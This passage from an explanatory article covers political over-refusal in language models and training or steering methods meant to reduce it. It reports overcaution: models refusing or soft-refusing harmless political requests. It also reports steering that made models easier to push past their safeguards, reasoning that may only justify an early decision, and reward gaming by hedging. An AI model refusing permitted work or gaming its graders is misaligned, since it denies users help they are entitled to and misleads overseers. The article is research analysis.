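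None of these requests were chosen for their politics, but explaining refusals suits the problem. A model trained to give a stock refusal when asked for a threat against an abortion doctor could learn to refuse because of the word "abortion" as easily as because of the threat. To predict the reply "threatening someone is a crime", it has to recognize the threat. This only helps if the explanations are right. If the training replies said that abortion is a divisive subject, they would teach the model to refuse because of the topic more directly than any stock refusal could.

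### Judging the answer instead of the request

Training can also weaken a cue in the request by rewarding the model for what it writes in response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. With safe completions, the model can also give partial or general help that stays within the rules.

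To create the first training examples, the researchers attach the relevant written policy to each request and give both to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then remove the policy from the requests and train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers. Each reply is a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal that offers an alternative.

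In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores how well the answer keeps to the policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 requests about illegal activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's more helpful 30% of the time. GPT-5 beat the older, refusal-trained o3 by similar margins. However, an automatic grader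 rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe than its matched counterpart on malicious requests about illegal activities. The study measured helpfulness on benign requests but did not report an over-refusal rate. It had categories for illegal activities, erotic content, hate and private data, but not for politics.

How the reward would treat a political essay depends on the policy. Take the essay against the Affordable Care Act, with invented scores:

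| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety if the policy allows partisan essays | Reward | Safety if graders treat them as borderline | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The essay | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A survey of both sides | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A refusal with a suggestion | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Under the first policy, training favours the essay, however controversial the subject is. Under the second, it favours the survey of both sides, which is a soft refusal. Safe completions could therefore remove mistakes caused by judging requests too crudely, but not those caused by the policy or its graders. Safe completions might also turn some open refusals into soft ones, which are harder to count.

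### Reasoning over a written policy

The first stage of safe completions comes from deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method used for o1 and o3. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that each training request belongs to a category with a written policy, and the model learns to identify the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. If the policy on political content allows one-sided essays, a model that applies it should write them, whatever words the request contains.

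The reasoning may not make the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using each model's internal activity at the first piece of text in its reasoning, before it had written anything informative. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

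A probe's success doesn't show that the decision is final, so they also stopped the reasoning after its first 20% and had the model write eight separate answers. The eight nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, which suggests that the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

Similarly, no model handled both harmful and harmless requests better with reasoning turned on. The models treated between 70% and 97% of requests the same way with or without it. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both kinds, while the other three models tended to comply more with both. Many existing methods for making reasoning models safer also increased over-refusal.

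An early decision isn't necessarily bad, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. The models in the experiment are also much smaller than today's leading ones, which may make more use of their reasoning. But if a spurious cue determines the decision before the reasoning begins, the model may only use the policy to justify it. To check for this, researchers could repeat the experiment on paired political prompts and see whether the probe predicts different decisions for the two sides.

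### Rewarding equal treatment

Phan and colleagues tried to reward a model for treating political sides alike, which none of these methods does. Their political consistency training uses reinforcement learning on about 1,000 requests.

They used a language model to pick roughly 500 issues with a clear left-right divide from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. From these they made two sets of 500 requests. One set has questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is. The other has open-ended requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]."

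Two AI judges score the answers. The helpfulness judge scores each answer in the first set from 0 for a refusal to 5 for direct, thoughtful help. Those scores become rewards ranging from −4 to 2, so refusing brings a heavy penalty.

The sentiment judge handles the open questions. For each topic, it sees one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, both written in advance by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It places the new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 is balanced, and separately scores its substance from 0 to 2. The full reward is:

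- r = r_help(h) for requests to say how good or bad something is
- r = r_bias(b) × r_substance(a) for open questions

Here h is the helpfulness score, b the position on the left-right scale and a the score for substance. For open questions, the published values give these rewards:

| Answer to an open question | Points for balance | Points for substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
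| Slightly slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but noncommittal | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The two factors prevent different kinds of cheating. If only balance counted, a model could do well by hedging on every subject, since a noncommittal answer would earn as much as a substantive one. Scoring only substance would reward a strongly slanted answer as much as a balanced one. The two judges also guard against different failures. With the sentiment judge alone, a model could learn to be equally cautious with everyone, much as Claude 3 Opus scored well on balance because it helped neither side much. A model trained with only the helpfulness judge could learn to adopt whatever slant a request invites, and might do so more readily for one side.

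Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, then tested it on their 50 paired subjects and on Anthropic's paired prompts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency (similar tone and framing for both sides) | 21% | 62% |
| Helpfulness consistency (average helpfulness across both sides) | 52% | 95% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's pairs | 4% | 0% |
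| Answers there that mention opposing views | 39% | 43% |

The trained model beat every commercial model in the main comparison on both consistency scores, although it is far smaller than most of them. Most of the improvement on Anthropic's pairs can't have come from fewer refusals, because 18 of every 100 pairs were uneven before training and refusals could account for at most 8 of those.

AI models did nearly all the judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the slanted examples and scored the training answers, and GPT-5.5 scored the final test. With three other AI judges, sentiment consistency after training ranged from 45% to 60%, and all three still ranked the trained model above the six leading models they scored, but AI judges could share a bias. If Gemini's right-wing examples were more extreme than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them would lean right, and the trained model would learn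 to treat that lean as balanced. Having people from both parties rate a sample of the answers would be a useful check.

A midpoint is also a questionable target on factual questions. Phan and colleagues say their method addresses only the contested gap between left and right and leaves points of consensus unchanged, but this requires the judge to recognize the consensus.

Their main results include no test of harmful requests. Training that penalizes every refusal in its first set of prompts might weaken other refusals, since learning to answer one request affects how a model responds to similar ones. "Tell me how bad this politician is" is fairly close to a request to harass the politician. A developer could guard against this by mixing in harmful political requests from both sides and giving a high reward only for refusing them.

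### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which can hide serious errors on a small group of examples. In the lopsided training set described earlier, only 20 of 2,000 requests were both political and harmless. A model that refused all 20 and judged every other request correctly would be right 99% of the time.

A different objective, known as group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on whichever group the model handles worst:

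minimize over θ: max over g of (1 / n_g) × Σ ℓ(θ; request, reply)

θ is the model's parameters, g is a group of requests, n_g is the number of requests in g, and the sum is over the requests in g. For refusals, there could be six groups, made by dividing both harmful and harmless requests into side A, side B and undisputed subjects.

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.02 on most requests but 3.0 on the 20 harmless political ones, and another has a loss of 0.10 on every request. The first model has the lower average loss, about 0.05 compared with 0.10, so it does better under ordinary training. The second has the lower worst-group loss, 0.10 compared with 3.0, so it does better under the new objective.

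In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and increases it when the group's loss is high:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(η × loss)

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 3.0 and 0.1, one step with η = 0.5 changes their weights to 0.81 and 0.19. The group with the higher loss then has about four times as much influence on the next update as the other. Harmful requests form their own groups, so the model can't improve its score just by answering everything.

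The method requires a group label for each training request. Developers already label requests as harmful or harmless, but someone would also have to label the political side, which keyword searches can't do reliably. If the labels recorded only whether a subject was disputed, the objective wouldn't measure whether a model treated side A badly and side B well. Wrong harm labels would be worse, because if raters had marked harmless essays as ones to refuse, the method would put particular emphasis on teaching those refusals. The classifier repairs that assumed correct labels have the same problem.

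A large model can also memorize a very small group, such as ten harmless requests for side A. This brings the group's training loss close to zero without changing how the model treats new requests. Testing on separate requests would reveal the problem, but fixing it would probably take more examples. None of the refusal repairs described above uses this objective, so its effect on political refusals is still theoretical.

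### Steering a finished model

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining. *Refusal Steering* (December 2025) used it to remove refusals on subjects that are sensitive in China. The researchers learned a direction from refused and answered prompts, then shifted the model's activity slightly along it, away from refusal, at several layers. Their count of refusals includes evasive answers and government talking points, so it covers many soft refusals.

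| Model | Political prompts refused, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

In the largest model, political refusals are apparently separate enough from safety refusals that the method can remove the political ones and keep the others. In the small models, the two seem to overlap. However, the result for the largest model comes from the best of eight versions of the method. With the other seven, the model refused only 81% to 92% of the harmful requests. The best version also lowered accuracy on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%.

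Given Chinese law, the original refusals were likely at least partly deliberate, so this experiment shows that developers can remove political refusals after training, whatever caused them. It does not compare the political left and right.

Steering a model to reduce over-refusal can also weaken its safety in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé examined this kind of steering in several small open models. The models kept most of their general abilities and usually still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to misuse when someone deliberately tried to get around their safeguards. This happened even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Testing a steered model only on direct harmful requests is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

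### The price of equal treatment

Adding harmless counterparts is simple, but someone has to decide where harm begins. Contrastive refinement and steering require access to the model's internals, which outside companies don't have for Claude or ChatGPT. Steering is the easiest of these repairs to reverse because it leaves the trained model unchanged. Political consistency training depends on the judges' idea of balance.

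A repair can also close the gap between political sides in ways that nobody wants. In this invented example, a model starts out refusing one side's harmless requests much more often than the other's:

| | Harmless, side A refused | Harmless, side B refused | Harmful requests refused | Good answers, side A | Good answers, side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 22% | 95% | 90% | 72% |
| Repair 1 | 22% | 22% | 97% | 72% | 72% |
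| Repair 2 | 2% | 2% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Repair 3 | 2% | 2% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Repair 4 | 3% | 3% | 94% | 89% | 89% |

All four repairs remove the gap in refusals between the two sides. The first makes the model refuse side A more often, and the second loses a quarter of the model's safety refusals. The third replaces refusals for side B with weak or slanted answers, much as newer Qwen models stopped refusing questions about China but gave more of the official line. A developer would want only the fourth, and distinguishing it from the others requires every column of the table.

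The first outcome is tempting because it is easy to achieve and looks fair. Anthropic's website instructions had a milder form of this effect on Claude Opus 4.7, whose balance improved by about as much as its helpfulness fell. A company worried about accusations of bias might accept that tradeoff, since users who get a cautious answer can't easily tell that users on the other side got one too.

So far, each political study fills in only part of such a table. López-Ávila and colleagues measured harmless and harmful requests but not the two political sides, and *Refusal Steering* did the same for subjects sensitive in China. Phan and colleagues measured the two sides and the quality of the answers, but apparently not refusals of harmful requests. Combining their paired subjects with the harmful and harmless political pairs from López-Ávila and colleagues would fill in most of the table, if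 someone labelled the political side of each pair.
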